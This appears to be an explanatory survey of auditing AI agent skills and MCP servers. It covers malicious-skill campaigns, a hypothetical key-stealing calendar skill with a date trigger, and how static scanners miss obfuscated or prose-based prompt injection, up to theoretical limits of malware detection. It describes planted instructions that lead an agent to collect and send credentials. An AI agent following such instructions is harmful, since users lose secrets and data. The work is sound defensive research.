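# Static and Dynamic Auditing of AI Agent Tools: Detecting Behaviour Hidden Until Runtime

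## Agent tools and how they are checked before use

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks on a computer. The model reads files, runs commands and calls web services, and it uses the results to choose its next step. Users can give an agent new abilities by installing *agent tools*, which are third-party extensions that an agent can load or call. The main kinds are agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts, and MCP servers, which are programs that an agent calls over a common protocol.

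Either one brings a stranger's work onto the user's machine or into the user's accounts. Users, companies and marketplaces therefore try to judge a tool before anyone relies on it, mostly by reading its files. But a tool may do things when it runs that are not evident from its files.

### Agent skills

Agent Skills, the site of the open standard, defines a skill as a folder containing a file called SKILL.md, which holds a name, a description and instructions in ordinary language. No other file is required, but the author may add scripts, reference documents, templates or anything else. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the format in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. Coding agents from OpenAI and Google now load skills too.

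An agent loads a skill in stages. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Agent Skills* illustrates this with a skill for handling PDF files. At startup, the agent loads only the name and description of each installed skill. When a request matches a description, the agent reads the instructions in that skill's SKILL.md. It opens other files only when the task calls for them, so if a user only wants the text of a PDF, the agent doesn't open the guide to filling in forms.

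When an agent runs a script, by contrast, only the output enters the model's context (the text available to the model), not the code. This gives the model less text to process, but it also means that the model has normally not read a script before deciding to run it. The agent therefore can't use its own judgement to check the code unless someone asks it to read the script first.

### MCP servers

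An MCP server is a program that offers callable functions to an agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A calendar server might offer one function that lists events and another that adds them. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented the protocol as a replacement for the custom connection that every new data source used to require. In July 2026, the project that maintains the standard reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

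*Beyond the Protocol* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2025) traces a request from start to finish. The agent application starts or connects to the server, which returns a list of its functions, each with a plain-language description. When the user makes a request, the application passes it to the model with those descriptions. The model picks a function and fills in its arguments, such as a range of dates. The application sends the call, and the server runs its code, often contacting an outside service. The result goes back to the model, which writes an answer for the user. Under the July 2026 version of the protocol, each call is a self-contained message with the function's name and arguments. The model therefore receives the function's description and result, but not its code.

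How easily an auditor can inspect that code depends on where it runs. The Model Context Protocol documentation gives two examples, a local file-system server on the user's own machine and a remote server that the software company Sentry runs on its own platform. An auditor can read the local server's files. A remote server sends the user descriptions and answers, and an outside auditor cannot read its code unless the operator provides it.

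### Who publishes them, and who looks

Almost anyone can publish a skill or an MCP server. *Elementary, My Dear Watson* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the marketplace ClawHub had over 30,000 skills in March 2026, and that SkillsMP, which indexes skills from public code repositories, had over 546,000. Song and colleagues found more than 13,000 MCP servers on the platform MCP.so in June 2025.

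Platforms vary in how they vet skills. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, found that neither SkillsMP nor a second registry, skills.rest, enforces any central review of what it lists. According to Wang and colleagues, ClawHub scans skills with its own scanner and VirusTotal, a service that runs files past many antivirus products. Anthropic lets enterprise customers turn on scanning for skills that people upload in its Claude app, but this does not cover skills that arrive through its programming interface.

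Song and colleagues uploaded a test server to three MCP platforms, and all three accepted it. The server was harmless and was documented as harmless, so a careful reviewer might have accepted it too, and the result is weaker evidence of poor vetting than it first appears. Their user study is more worrying, because the 20 participants consistently struggled to tell four malicious servers from eight benign ones on a mock marketplace.

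### Harm with the user's privileges

A program normally runs with the privileges of the account that starts it, so it can open any file the user can open. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a skill has the same network access as any other program on the computer. The same skill, run through Anthropic's programming interface, runs in a closed container with no network access. The danger of a skill therefore depends partly on where it runs. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) document *Security Best Practices* also warns that local servers can execute any command with the privileges of the application that launched them. Only remote MCP servers run on separately administered machines, though Liu and colleagues present this as a difference between skills and MCP servers in general.

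Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that a malicious skill doesn't need to exploit a software flaw to break in, because the user has already given it access.

A tool can cause harm through a script when it runs, or through its instructions, because an agent acts on ordinary language. A line in SKILL.md may direct the agent to collect a password file and attach it to a message, which the agent does with its own legitimate functions. The description of an MCP function can carry the same kind of instruction, and the user may not see it, since the model receives the full text while the user's screen may show a shortened version. In Song and colleagues' experiments on five leading models of 2025, attacks through malicious servers succeeded in about 66% of attempts on average. The figure is weak evidence about current models, but the experiments show that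 text alone can be enough to cause harm.

Some skills need both. Wang and colleagues describe one that looked like a tool for fixing remote-access problems. Its instructions directed the agent to prepare a diagnostic bundle. A configuration file added the user's cloud credentials to the bundle and supplied an upload address, and a script sent the bundle there. Each file could pass for routine maintenance when read alone.

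### The calendar-export example

An invented skill called calendar-export will serve as the example from here on. According to its description, the skill copies the user's events to an online calendar service. Its script does this by reading the events and sending them to the service's address. On the same run, the script also opens the file that holds the user's private key, a secret that lets a developer log in to other machines, and sends the key to a second address that is not in the documentation.

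A legitimate export and a theft both read a file and send data over the network. They differ in which file they read, where they send the data, and whether the user agreed. If a tool is meant to send data, sending data is not suspicious in itself.

The *payload* is the part of a malicious tool that does the harm, here the code that reads and sends the key. *Obfuscation* means changing how a payload looks without changing what it does. For example, the script might store the second address in a scrambled form that a reader wouldn't recognise, and restore it only when the program runs. A *trigger* is a condition that must hold before the payload runs, such as a date, a certain input or a certain kind of machine. If calendar-export steals the key only on the last day of the month, it behaves like a normal exporter on every other day.

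*Static analysis* judges a tool from its files without running it. A person can read the script, or a program can search the folder for known patterns. Anthropic advises users to review every bundled file for network calls or file access that do not fit the stated purpose, which amounts to static analysis by hand. *Dynamic analysis* judges a tool from what it does while running. The auditor runs it in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that records which files the tool opens and which addresses it contacts. If calendar-export runs in a sandbox with a fake key file on a day when its trigger holds, the record should show it opening that file and connecting to the second address, however well the script disguised these actions. On any other day, the record will show only an ordinary export.

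Static checks are fast enough to apply to every tool on a marketplace. Running a tool takes longer, occupies a machine, and reveals only what happened on that run. Of the six skill scanners that Wang and colleagues compared, only one runs the skill. Combining static and dynamic analysis is called *hybrid auditing*.

### How to score a check

Three numbers describe how well any check performs. In a hypothetical marketplace of 1,000 tools, 20 are malicious and a check flags 65.

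| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious tools | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Benign tools | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

*Recall* is the share of malicious tools that the check flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of benign tools that the check flags, 49 of 980, or 5%. *Precision* is the share of flagged tools that are malicious, 16 of 65, or about 25%.

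Three out of four alarms in the table are false, even though the false-positive rate is only 5%, because benign tools are so much more common than malicious ones. If the marketplace grows to 10,000 tools and still has only 20 malicious ones, the same check, with the same recall and false-positive rate, flags 16 malicious tools and 499 benign ones, and its precision drops to 3%. A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of the tested tools was malicious. Low precision creates extra work for whoever examines the flagged tools, while users are exposed to the malicious tools that a check with low recall misses.

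### ClawHavoc and the disputed size of the problem

In early February 2026, the security company Koi published an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, the marketplace for the self-hosted AI assistant OpenClaw. Koi (2026) counted 341 malicious skills and attributed 335 of them to what appeared to be a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. An OpenClaw agent helped with the audit, and Koi researcher Oren Yomtov validated each finding.

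The skills were disguised as useful tools: 111 for cryptocurrency, 57 for YouTube, and 17 for connecting an agent to Gmail, Google Calendar and similar services. Their professional-looking documentation included a prerequisites section with instructions to install a helper program from another site before first use. On Macs, the helper was Atomic Stealer, as The Hacker News (2026) also reported. Criminals rent this program for $500 to $1,000 a month to steal passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. On Windows, the helper was a trojan that could log keystrokes. The harmful program was never in the skill's folder, so a scanner reading that folder would find some documentation and a link.

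The six skills outside the campaign worked in other ways. Two provided a working search of the betting site Polymarket, but running an ordinary search also gave the attacker remote control of the machine. The line responsible was among hundreds of lines of working code. Another skill was presented as a weather tool, but it read the file where the agent stores its secrets and sent the contents to an outside address. It was barely disguised and is essentially a simple version of calendar-export.

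Koi sells protection against such tools, so it benefits from reporting large numbers. But it published the names of all 341 skills, so others can check the count. By 16 February its total had risen to 824, but the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and the share of them that Koi counted had fallen from 12% to under 8%.

Other estimates differ widely. Unit 42 reports that Bitdefender found malicious payloads in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the platform's first weeks. Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380 from their two registries. Palmer (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* that the antivirus company ESET examined 900,000 skills, and that the number it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000 in the first half of 2026. The later number is about a third of one per cent of the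 skills examined, although ESET considered more than 25,000 suspicious. These studies covered different marketplaces in different months and defined "malicious" differently, so they do not establish a single rate, and none of them counted victims.

The problem continued after the first wave. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that the firm AIR Security found 487 public code repositories on 26 November that still carried a malware kit, which an attacker had been spreading through fake copies of popular skills. Most of these repositories were copies of others. The marketplace skills.sh still offered one of the malicious skills, and its listing showed three independent security audits, all marked as passed.

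An auditor can learn some facts about a tool by reading its files carefully, as with the weather tool. Other facts, such as what a linked site will deliver on a given day, can only be observed by running the tool. The auditor has to work out which facts require running it. Because running every tool takes far more resources than reading every tool, the auditor also has to decide how to divide resources between the two.

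## How static scanners judge a tool

A static scanner checks the files in a tool's folder and turns the findings into a verdict, usually a score with a cut-off for blocking. The checks range from searching for suspicious words to having a language model read the whole folder, and most scanners combine several. Two open-source scanners, NVIDIA's *SkillSpector* and Cisco's *Skill Scanner*, cover most of that range. ClawHub runs *SkillSpector* on the skills it lists.

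### Text patterns, syntax trees and data flow

The simplest check searches the files for text. Each rule is usually a regular expression, a pattern that can match many different strings, so one rule can match any web address or any path to a key file. YARA, a common format for malware signatures, also supports byte sequences and logical conditions, such as requiring one string and either of two others.

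Text search cannot distinguish between a tool that uses a command and one that only mentions it. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills and reviewed the errors by hand. One scanner mistook an ordinary JavaScript function declaration for a command that builds and runs new code. Others flagged harmless sentences because they contained words such as "system" or "policy".

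Syntax-tree rules avoid some of these mistakes. The scanner parses a program into a tree in which each node is a grammatical unit, such as a function call with its arguments. A rule can then look for calls to a function that executes text as code, and ignore the function's name in a comment. SkillSpector has eight such rules and gives its highest severity rating to programs that execute text taken from the network or decoded from another form.

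In calendar-export, such rules would find calls that open files and send data, as they would in any legitimate exporter. To determine which data goes where, the scanner needs *taint tracking*, which labels sensitive data at its source and follows the label through the program. When the script reads the private key into a variable, the variable gets the label, and so does any encoded copy the script then makes. The scanner reports a finding when labelled data reaches a *sink*, a point where data leaves the program or gets executed.

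SkillSpector rates a data flow to the network as critical if it carries credentials and as high if it carries any other file contents. A critical finding adds 50 points to the skill's score and a high one adds 25, and the scanner multiplies the total by 1.3 if the skill contains an executable script. It recommends against installing any skill that scores above 50. On these flows alone, an honest calendar exporter would score 32.5 and get a caution, while the malicious version would score 97.5. One more high-severity finding would push the honest exporter's score above 50.

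Tracing works only in languages the scanner has an analyser for. Cisco lists Python files and chained shell commands as covered. Data can also flow through the agent itself, as when SKILL.md contains an instruction to attach a password file to a message. The check cannot trace that flow because no program in the folder contains it.

### Statistical tests and declared capabilities

Encoded or encrypted content has a different statistical profile from ordinary text, and a scanner can measure this without decoding anything. The usual measure is Shannon entropy. If character *i* makes up a share *p*ᵢ of a text, its entropy in bits per character is

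H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

A file that repeats one letter has an entropy of 0 bits per character, and a file that uses 64 characters equally often has an entropy of 6. Prose and source code fall in between because some characters are much more common than others. The scanner compares a file's entropy with a baseline from benign skills. If benign scripts average 4.6 bits with a standard deviation of 0.3, a script at 5.8 bits is four standard deviations above the average, a strong anomaly. But an embedded logo can produce the same anomaly as a hidden program, since the test measures only how often each character appears.

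Another check compares what a skill declares with what its code can do. A skill described as a text formatter deserves a closer look if it opens network connections. Real cases give this check some support, since Liu and colleagues found undocumented functions in 73% of the malicious skills they confirmed. In practice, though, the declarations are poor. When Yang and colleagues examined findings of this type on benign skills, 43% reflected a real but harmless mismatch, such as overly broad permissions, and another 18% arose because the skill declared no permissions at all. The rest were wrong or poorly supported. For instance, Cisco's scanner reported undeclared use of the command line by a skill that had declared it in a slightly longer form than the rule covered.

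Calendar-export would probably pass this check because it declares that it reads files and uses the network, and a comparison at that level does not reveal the second address.

### Review by a language model

A language model can read the description, instructions and scripts together and judge whether each action serves the tool's stated purpose. This is still static analysis because none of the tool's code runs, although several papers call the combination of rules and a model "hybrid".

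Adding a language model to a scanner's rules helps most when the attack is written in ordinary language. In Yang and colleagues' tests on one set of such skills, Cisco's rules alone caught 7.5% of the malicious ones, and adding the open-weight model Qwen3.6 raised this to 96.8%. Over all their data, adding the model raised recall from 36% to 95% and the false-positive rate from 12% to 18%. The false-positive rate could not have fallen, because Cisco's scanner adds the model's findings to those from the rules and never removes any.

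In SkillSpector's second pass, a model can discard findings, so the effect on false alarms depends on the model. With Qwen3.6, the false-positive rate fell from 17% to 7% and recall rose from 52% to 69%. With GPT-5.4, recall reached 94% but the false-positive rate rose to 22%. NVIDIA puts precision with this pass at about 87%, and Yang and colleagues measured 86% to 94%. But 60% of the skills in their test set were malicious. In a marketplace where 20 of every 1,000 tools are malicious, the GPT-5.4 rates would give a precision of about 8%.

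Rules mostly miss attacks because they fail to find the payload, while scanners with a model often find it and then let the skill through. Such cases made up 64% to 90% of these scanners' misses, depending on the scanner. One reviewer, skill-vetter, is a skill that guides a coding agent through an inspection. It dismissed malicious instructions 92 times because the folder contained no executable code to carry them out. Some of those instructions told users to run a script from elsewhere, which is how the ClawHavoc skills worked.

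A scanner can also give the same skill different verdicts on different runs. Yang and colleagues ran each model-based scanner three times with identical settings on 129 skills from real marketplaces. The verdict changed between runs for 57% of the skills with SkillSpector, 64% with AI-Infra-Guard (from the Chinese company Tencent) and 16% with Cisco's scanner. The average accuracy scores hardly moved, so a developer who scans one skill once would not learn of the problem from a benchmark that reports only averages.

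Model review is also slower. It took 20 to 271 seconds per skill on average and cost up to 55 cents. Three of the four rule-only scanners finished in four seconds or less.

### SkillsMetric, stage by stage

Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsMetric*, built a scanner from the checks that need no language model and measured which attacks it caught. It has five stages. Each gives the skill a value between 0 and 100, and the scanner adds up the values with fixed weights:

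S = 0.15*s*₁ + 0.20*s*₂ + 0.30*s*₃ + 0.15*s*₄ + 0.10*s*₅ + bonus

The table applies the formula to invented values for a version of calendar-export that encodes the key before sending it.

| Stage | What it measures | Weight | Value | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pattern density | Dangerous keywords and constructs, relative to length | 0.15 | 40 | 6 |
| 2. Statistical anomaly | Entropy, compressibility and similar properties | 0.20 | 20 | 4 |
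| 3. Data-flow taint | Chains from a sensitive source to a sink | 0.30 | 100 | 30 |
| 4. Import anomaly | Unusual combinations of software libraries | 0.15 | 60 | 9 |
| 5. Capability mismatch | Declared against actual capabilities | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total before bonus | | 0.90 | | 49 |

The taint stage gives its maximum value because the script completes the chain by reading a secret, transforming it and sending it. The import stage reacts to a program that loads libraries for network access, encoding and operating-system functions together. The last value is zero because the skill declares its network access.

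SkillsMetric adds a bonus of 5 points when two stages fire and 10 when three or more do. Stage 2 doesn't count towards the bonus, which is meant to reward independent evidence, because content with high entropy usually sets off the pattern stage as well. In the example, stages 1, 3 and 4 fire, which brings the score to 59. SkillsMetric rates scores below 10 as safe, 10 to 24 as low, 25 to 44 as medium, 45 to 69 as high, and 70 or more as critical. It flags any skill that scores 25 or more, so it would flag calendar-export even without the bonus.

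Chen and colleagues set the weights by hand. Taint has the largest weight because complete chains are rare in benign code, and capability mismatch has the smallest because tool authors write their declarations inconsistently. They add the stage scores instead of multiplying them because many attacks leave traces in only one or two stages, and a single zero would make the whole product zero.

Taint is also the only stage with enough weight to push a skill over the threshold by itself, since the others contribute at most 20 points each. If the scanner failed to trace the key in the example, the remaining stages would give 19 points plus a bonus of 5, and the skill would pass with 24.

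### What SkillsMetric caught

The test set contained 2,000 benign and 266 malicious skills. Chen and colleagues made 199 of the malicious ones by inserting attacks into real benign skills, and wrote the others themselves. The table gives results for 10 of the 16 attack types.

| Attack type | Skills tested | Caught | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | 28 | 26 | 93% |
| Payload hidden in other data (steganography) | 28 | 26 | 93% |
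| Dangerous command in plain view | 29 | 24 | 83% |
| Backdoor that survives a restart or a new session | 11 | 7 | 64% |
| Encoded payload | 29 | 13 | 45% |
| Execution of a binary program | 19 | 8 | 42% |
| Prompt injection | 12 | 5 | 42% |
| Script from a remote address | 29 | 8 | 28% |
| Tampering with system settings | 9 | 2 | 22% |
| Destruction of files on the host | 11 | 0 | 0% |

Data exfiltration is the easiest type to detect because it needs a source and a sink, which the taint stage looks for, and that stage has the most weight. Destroying a user's files needs neither a source nor a sink. The test skills deleted files with standard commands that clean-up scripts also use. They made no network connection, contained nothing encoded and loaded no unusual library. Flagging every deletion command would also flag many legitimate skills. Whether a deletion is harmful depends on which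 folder it removes and whether the user wanted it removed, and none of the five stages checks either.

Prompt injection uses text in SKILL.md to steer the agent towards the attacker's aims. When that text is pure prose, these stages have little to measure. The five cases that SkillsMetric caught had code blocks in the text. A remote script keeps the harmful code on another machine, so the folder holds only the command that fetches it. The weak result on encoded payloads is part of a wider drop in detection under obfuscation.

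The samples are small, and three further types had only two or three each. At the 95% confidence level, catching 0 of 11 is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 28%, and catching 5 of 12 with a rate anywhere from 15% to 72%. The ranking of exfiltration above file destruction is reliable, but the exact percentages for the rarer types are very imprecise.

Overall recall was 62%. Chen and colleagues report 63% precision from a single run with the threshold at 25, and 89% from five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and tests on each in turn. Recall was almost identical in both, so the difference in precision comes from false alarms. The percentages imply about 96 flagged benign skills in the single run and about 20 in the cross-validation.

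The paper doesn't explain the gap. The cross-validation may have chosen a new threshold for each part. A slightly higher threshold could have cleared many benign skills with scores just above 25 while missing almost no additional malicious ones. In the hypothetical marketplace with 20 malicious tools among 1,000, the first false-positive rate gives a precision of about 21% and the second about 56%. Both precision figures may be too high, because 1,600 of the 2,000 benign skills had no scripts and so contained little that the code checks could flag.

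Chen and colleagues ran SkillsMetric on 138,133 public skills at 142 a second, or about 16 minutes in total. They propose it as the first tier of a longer process. To stay within download limits, they scanned only the SKILL.md files, so the measured speed doesn't include reading the accompanying scripts, where most of the taint tracking would happen.

### Comparing scanners on the same skills

In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) compared existing scanners before building their own framework, which adds runtime evidence. They collected 700 skills, used 560 to choose settings and kept 80 malicious and 60 benign ones for the final test. Microsoft's OSS-Detect-Backdoor and a large collection of YARA rules were not written for agent skills. The researchers counted a skill as flagged by OSS-Detect-Backdoor once it had six alerts, by the YARA rules once it had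 eleven, and by Cisco's scanner without a model once it had one. For Cisco's scanner with a model, they used its own verdict.

| Scanner | Malicious skills flagged (of 80) | Benign skills flagged (of 60) | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 26 | 17 | 33% | 28% |
| YARA rules | 73 | 49 | 91% | 82% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 73 | 33 | 91% | 55% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a model | 68 | 40 | 85% | 67% |

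A scanner that flagged all 140 skills would have a precision of 57%. YARA's precision was 60%, so its verdict carried almost no information. OSS-Detect-Backdoor had fewer false alarms but missed two-thirds of the malicious skills.

The number of alerts does not separate malicious skills from benign ones. On average, benign skills triggered more alerts than malicious ones, with means of 11.7 and 6.3 for OSS-Detect-Backdoor and 106 and 60 for the YARA rules. A few benign skills with hundreds of alerts raise the benign means, and the YARA medians are nearly equal, at 55 and 54.5. Size is a likely reason, because a longer skill gives the rules more text to match. SkillsMetric's pattern stage divides by length, which should reduce this effect.

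Two features of the test make the scanners look worse. Truong-Le and colleagues took most of their benign skills from a curated public list without checking their security, so some of the alarms counted as false may be correct. The model they added to Cisco's scanner was small, with eight billion parameters. With stronger models, Yang and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of 17% to 18% for the same scanner, though on different skills.

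*AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing et al., 2026) tested scanners on 91 malicious and 50 benign tasks, each with an installed skill. Ten of the malicious skills came from ClawHub, and the researchers made the other 81 by adding attacks to popular skills. The best outside scanner, which combines rules with a language model, flagged 50 of the 91. Cisco's static rules flagged 26. The researchers' own reviewer, built from GPT-5.4-mini, flagged 80 with only two false alarms, but they had an advantage in writing its instructions because they had also designed most of the attacks.

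VirusTotal flagged none of the 91, partly because Zhuang and colleagues had replaced the dangerous destinations with harmless stand-ins to make the tests safe to run. Antivirus engines depend heavily on known files, strings and addresses. In *MalSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark of 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills, VirusTotal caught 88% of the 703 malicious skills that came from real marketplaces. Most of those delivered conventional malware, and two accounts had published 81% of them. VirusTotal caught 22% of all the malicious skills in the benchmark, which include thousands of generated attacks.

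Five of these comparisons include Cisco's scanner, run without a language model, and its results vary widely. The lowest result comes from *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which pooled skills from 13 public sources and tested scanners on three of them.

| Study | Malicious / benign skills | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truong-Le and colleagues | 80 / 60 | 91% | 55% |
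| Yang and colleagues | 886 / 591 | 36% | 12% |
| *MalSkillBench* | 3,944 / 4,000 | 36% | 10% |
| Zhuang and colleagues | 91 / 50 | 29% | 10% |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | 839 / 545 | 2.5% | 1.1% |

Much of the spread comes from how each team used the scanner. Truong-Le and colleagues counted any alert, while Yang and colleagues counted only findings of high or critical severity. Wang, Liu and colleagues also required high severity, and gave the scanner only the main instruction file, without scripts. A scanner's recall figure is therefore incomplete without the alert threshold and the files scanned.

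A scanner's measured accuracy also depends on where the test data comes from. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words in skills. It wrongly flagged 9% of benign skills in a random sample from its training sources, but 62% of those from sources it had not seen. It still caught 96% of the malicious ones, but much of what it had learned was evidently the writing style of particular collections.

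Different scanners also flag different skills. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared VirusTotal, a rule-based scanner and SkillSpector on 67,453 ClawHub skills. All three flagged the same skill in only 0.69% of cases, and 82% of the flagged skills were flagged by just one scanner. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub's automated review called malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector 14. SkillSpector had flagged three-quarters of the much larger group that the review called suspicious. Koc and colleagues, who work for NVIDIA and the foundation behind OpenClaw, argue that the scanners measure different things, since SkillSpector warns about the damage a skill could do and VirusTotal about known malware. The published labels come from the automated review, not from people, so the study doesn't establish which scanner was right.

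### Why legitimate tools look malicious

Chen and colleagues inspected the public skills with the highest SkillsMetric scores and found mostly legitimate security tools, such as antivirus scanners and skills for penetration testing (attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses). A penetration-testing skill runs commands, reads credentials and opens network connections to do its job. An antivirus skill may contain the same strings that malware signatures match. Chen and colleagues treat the 1.75% of skills that SkillsMetric flagged as a lower bound on risky content, but their finding that the top scorers were mostly legitimate weakens that interpretation.

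Scanners also raise false alarms about ordinary software. Yang and colleagues classified 2,790 findings behind false alarms, and the largest group, 36%, concerned access to credentials or local settings. Almost half of that group involved normal contact with a service. For example, a scanner blocked clawcall, a skill that makes phone calls for the user, because the skill sent an access key to ClawCall, the company that had issued the key. Another 9% of the findings concerned installation commands, including the official one for a widely used developer tool.

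In each case the scanner correctly identifies a sensitive action but can't tell whether it serves the user's purpose. *MalSkillBench* describes maliciousness as usually a relationship between what a skill does and what it is for, which no single line of code contains. Raising the severity of a rule doesn't help much. Blocking every skill that matched one rule for undeclared network access would have removed 48% of the malicious skills in Yang and colleagues' data, but also 29% of the benign ones.

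As a result, static scanners flag a large share of skills. SkillSpector advised against installing 46% of the roughly 84,500 ClawHub skills whose reports Yang and colleagues collected. *SkillGate* (2026) found that another scanner, ClawVet, would block about half of 1,500 benign skills. Users who see that many warnings have little reason to heed any one of them.

Better use of context can reduce the problem. Yang and colleagues rewrote skill-vetter's instructions to address the errors they had found, then tested them on fresh skills. With GPT-5.4, the new version blocked an average of 9 benign skills in one set of 150, down from 66, and missed fewer malicious ones. Across three models and three sets of skills, the overall result improved in eight of the nine tests and got worse in the other.

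### What static scanning does well

Because static scanning is fast, an auditor can rescan a whole marketplace whenever the rules change. It is also safe, since hostile code never runs. A rule-based finding points to a particular line that a person can check, and the same rules always give the same result on the same files.

Static scanning is most dependable when the evidence is something concrete in the skill's folder. VirusTotal recognised 99% of the real marketplace skills that delivered malware in *MalSkillBench*, with four false alarms among 4,000 benign skills, but it caught only 9% of the real skills that stole credentials. Cisco's rules found 77% of the generated attacks that download a program and then execute it, because both steps leave recognisable commands. Such checks can be very strict about what they flag. In Yang and colleagues' test, ClawHub's own rules blocked none of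 the 591 benign skills and caught 7% of the malicious ones, taking a twentieth of a second per skill.

Reading a tool's code also covers parts that would not execute if the tool were run on a given day. In the version of calendar-export with a date trigger, a taint tracker can follow the key to the network call whatever the date, as long as the code that sends the key is in the folder and in a form the tracker can parse.

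## What theory says about predicting a program's behaviour

Better rules would correct some of the scanners' mistakes, but no scanner could avoid them all. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can predict everything that programs will do, and since the 1980s security researchers have worked out what this means for detecting malware. Their results apply to running a tool as well as reading it.

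### Cohen's proof

Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, defined a virus as a program that can copy itself, possibly in altered form, into other programs. No procedure can separate viruses from all other programs without error. To prove this, Cohen assumed that such a procedure exists and derived a contradiction:

1. Suppose D is a perfect detector. Given the text of any program, it always finishes, and it returns "virus" if the program is a virus and "not a virus" if it isn't.
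2. D is itself a program, so another program can contain it. Build a program C that begins by running D on C's own text.
3. If D returns "virus", C stops. If D returns "not a virus", C infects another file.
4. In the first case C never infects anything, so D was wrong to call it a virus. In the second case C is a virus, and D was wrong to clear it.
5. D is therefore wrong about C whatever it returns, which contradicts the assumption that it is perfect.

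A more powerful detector would not help, because the same steps produce a program that contains that detector. The argument also applies to behaviour other than copying. If C sends the user's private key to a stranger instead of infecting a file, the same proof shows that no procedure can detect key theft in every program without error.

According to *Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis*, by Selçuk, Orhan and Batur, Franz Steinparz pointed out a small gap in the proof in 1991. If D is itself a virus, C infects files just by running D, so "virus" is the right answer. The proof therefore covers only detectors that are not viruses. Cohen's second proof, from 1989, relies on the halting problem and does not have this gap.

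### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will stop or run forever. Turing proved that no procedure gets this right for every program. Evans (2017) explains in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that a perfect virus detector could be used to solve the halting problem, so no such detector can exist. The same reasoning rules out a perfect detector of key theft.

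For any program P, we can build a longer program that runs P and then steals the key. The longer program reaches the theft only if P stops, so a perfect detector of key theft would reveal whether P stops. Turing proved that no program can determine this for every P. The argument also requires that P not steal the key itself. Evans handles the equivalent problem for viruses by redirecting everything P writes to temporary copies of the files, so that P has no lasting effect.

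Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem in 1953 that generalises this result. *Rice's theorem* applies to any property that depends only on what a program does, not on how it is written, and that some programs have and others lack. It states that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

The proof uses the same construction. Suppose an idle program, one that runs forever and does nothing visible, lacks the property, and let Q be a program that has it. For any program P, we can build a program that runs P invisibly and then behaves like Q. This new program has the property exactly when P stops, so deciding the property would solve the halting problem. If the idle program has the property, the same argument applies to the opposite property.

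Sending a key, deleting a folder and contacting an undocumented address are all properties of a program's behaviour. Containing the word "password" is a property of its text, which a scanner can check in any file. Static rules check the text for evidence of behaviour. Rice's original theorem concerns the results that programs compute. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves a version for anything an observer can see a program do, including forbidden operations.

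### Misses, false alarms and missing answers

An analyser that has to judge every program must therefore miss some cases, raise some false alarms or sometimes give no answer. The harmless task of deciding whether a program will ever print "hello" illustrates all three.

One analyser might run each program for 1,000 steps and clear it if it has not printed "hello". It would miss a program that counts to 2,000 and then prints the word. A high enough limit would catch that program but miss one that counts further.

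Another analyser might flag every program that contains an instruction to print "hello". It would wrongly flag a program that squares a whole number and prints "hello" only if the square leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. No square leaves that remainder, so the program never prints "hello".

A third analyser might run each program until it either prints "hello" or stops. This analyser would never return an answer for a program that counts upwards forever.

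Even a short, readable program can be hard to certify as safe. Pérez-Acle describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Such a number exists only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. The conjecture was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026, so anyone who certified the program as safe would have had to prove the conjecture.

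Designers can choose whether to accept more missed threats or more false alarms. An analyser could eliminate missed threats by flagging every program, or false alarms by flagging none, but real tools fall between these extremes. Selçuk and colleagues describe a detector from 2005 that compared programs with templates of malicious behaviour. It recognised all 14 variants of two families of email worm but none of the seven variants of a third. It raised no false alarms on a set of benign programs, but could not convert 2.2% of them into a form it could analyse.

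### An undetectable virus

Cohen thought that someone could still write a detector for any particular virus. His sample virus, for instance, put the same first line in every file it infected, so a detector only had to look for that line. However, Chess and White (2000), in *An Undetectable Computer Virus*, proved that for some viruses no detector can catch every instance without raising false alarms, even if researchers have a copy of the virus and have analysed it completely.

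Chess and White's example is a polymorphic virus, whose code differs from copy to copy. One part of the code determines whether a copy spreads, and the virus can replace that part with any program. For any detector, one version of the virus contains that detector and spreads only if the detector clears it. The detector is then wrong about that version, for the same reason as in Cohen's proof. Cohen had shown that every detector fails on some virus, possibly a different one for each detector, whereas Chess and White found a single virus on which every detector fails.

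They considered the practical effect small. No user would object if a detector flagged the version that doesn't spread, because it is almost identical to versions that do. Users care about false alarms on software they have. The theorems are more useful for judging advertising, since a buyer can dismiss any claim to detect "all possible viruses known and unknown" without studying the product.

### Opaque constants

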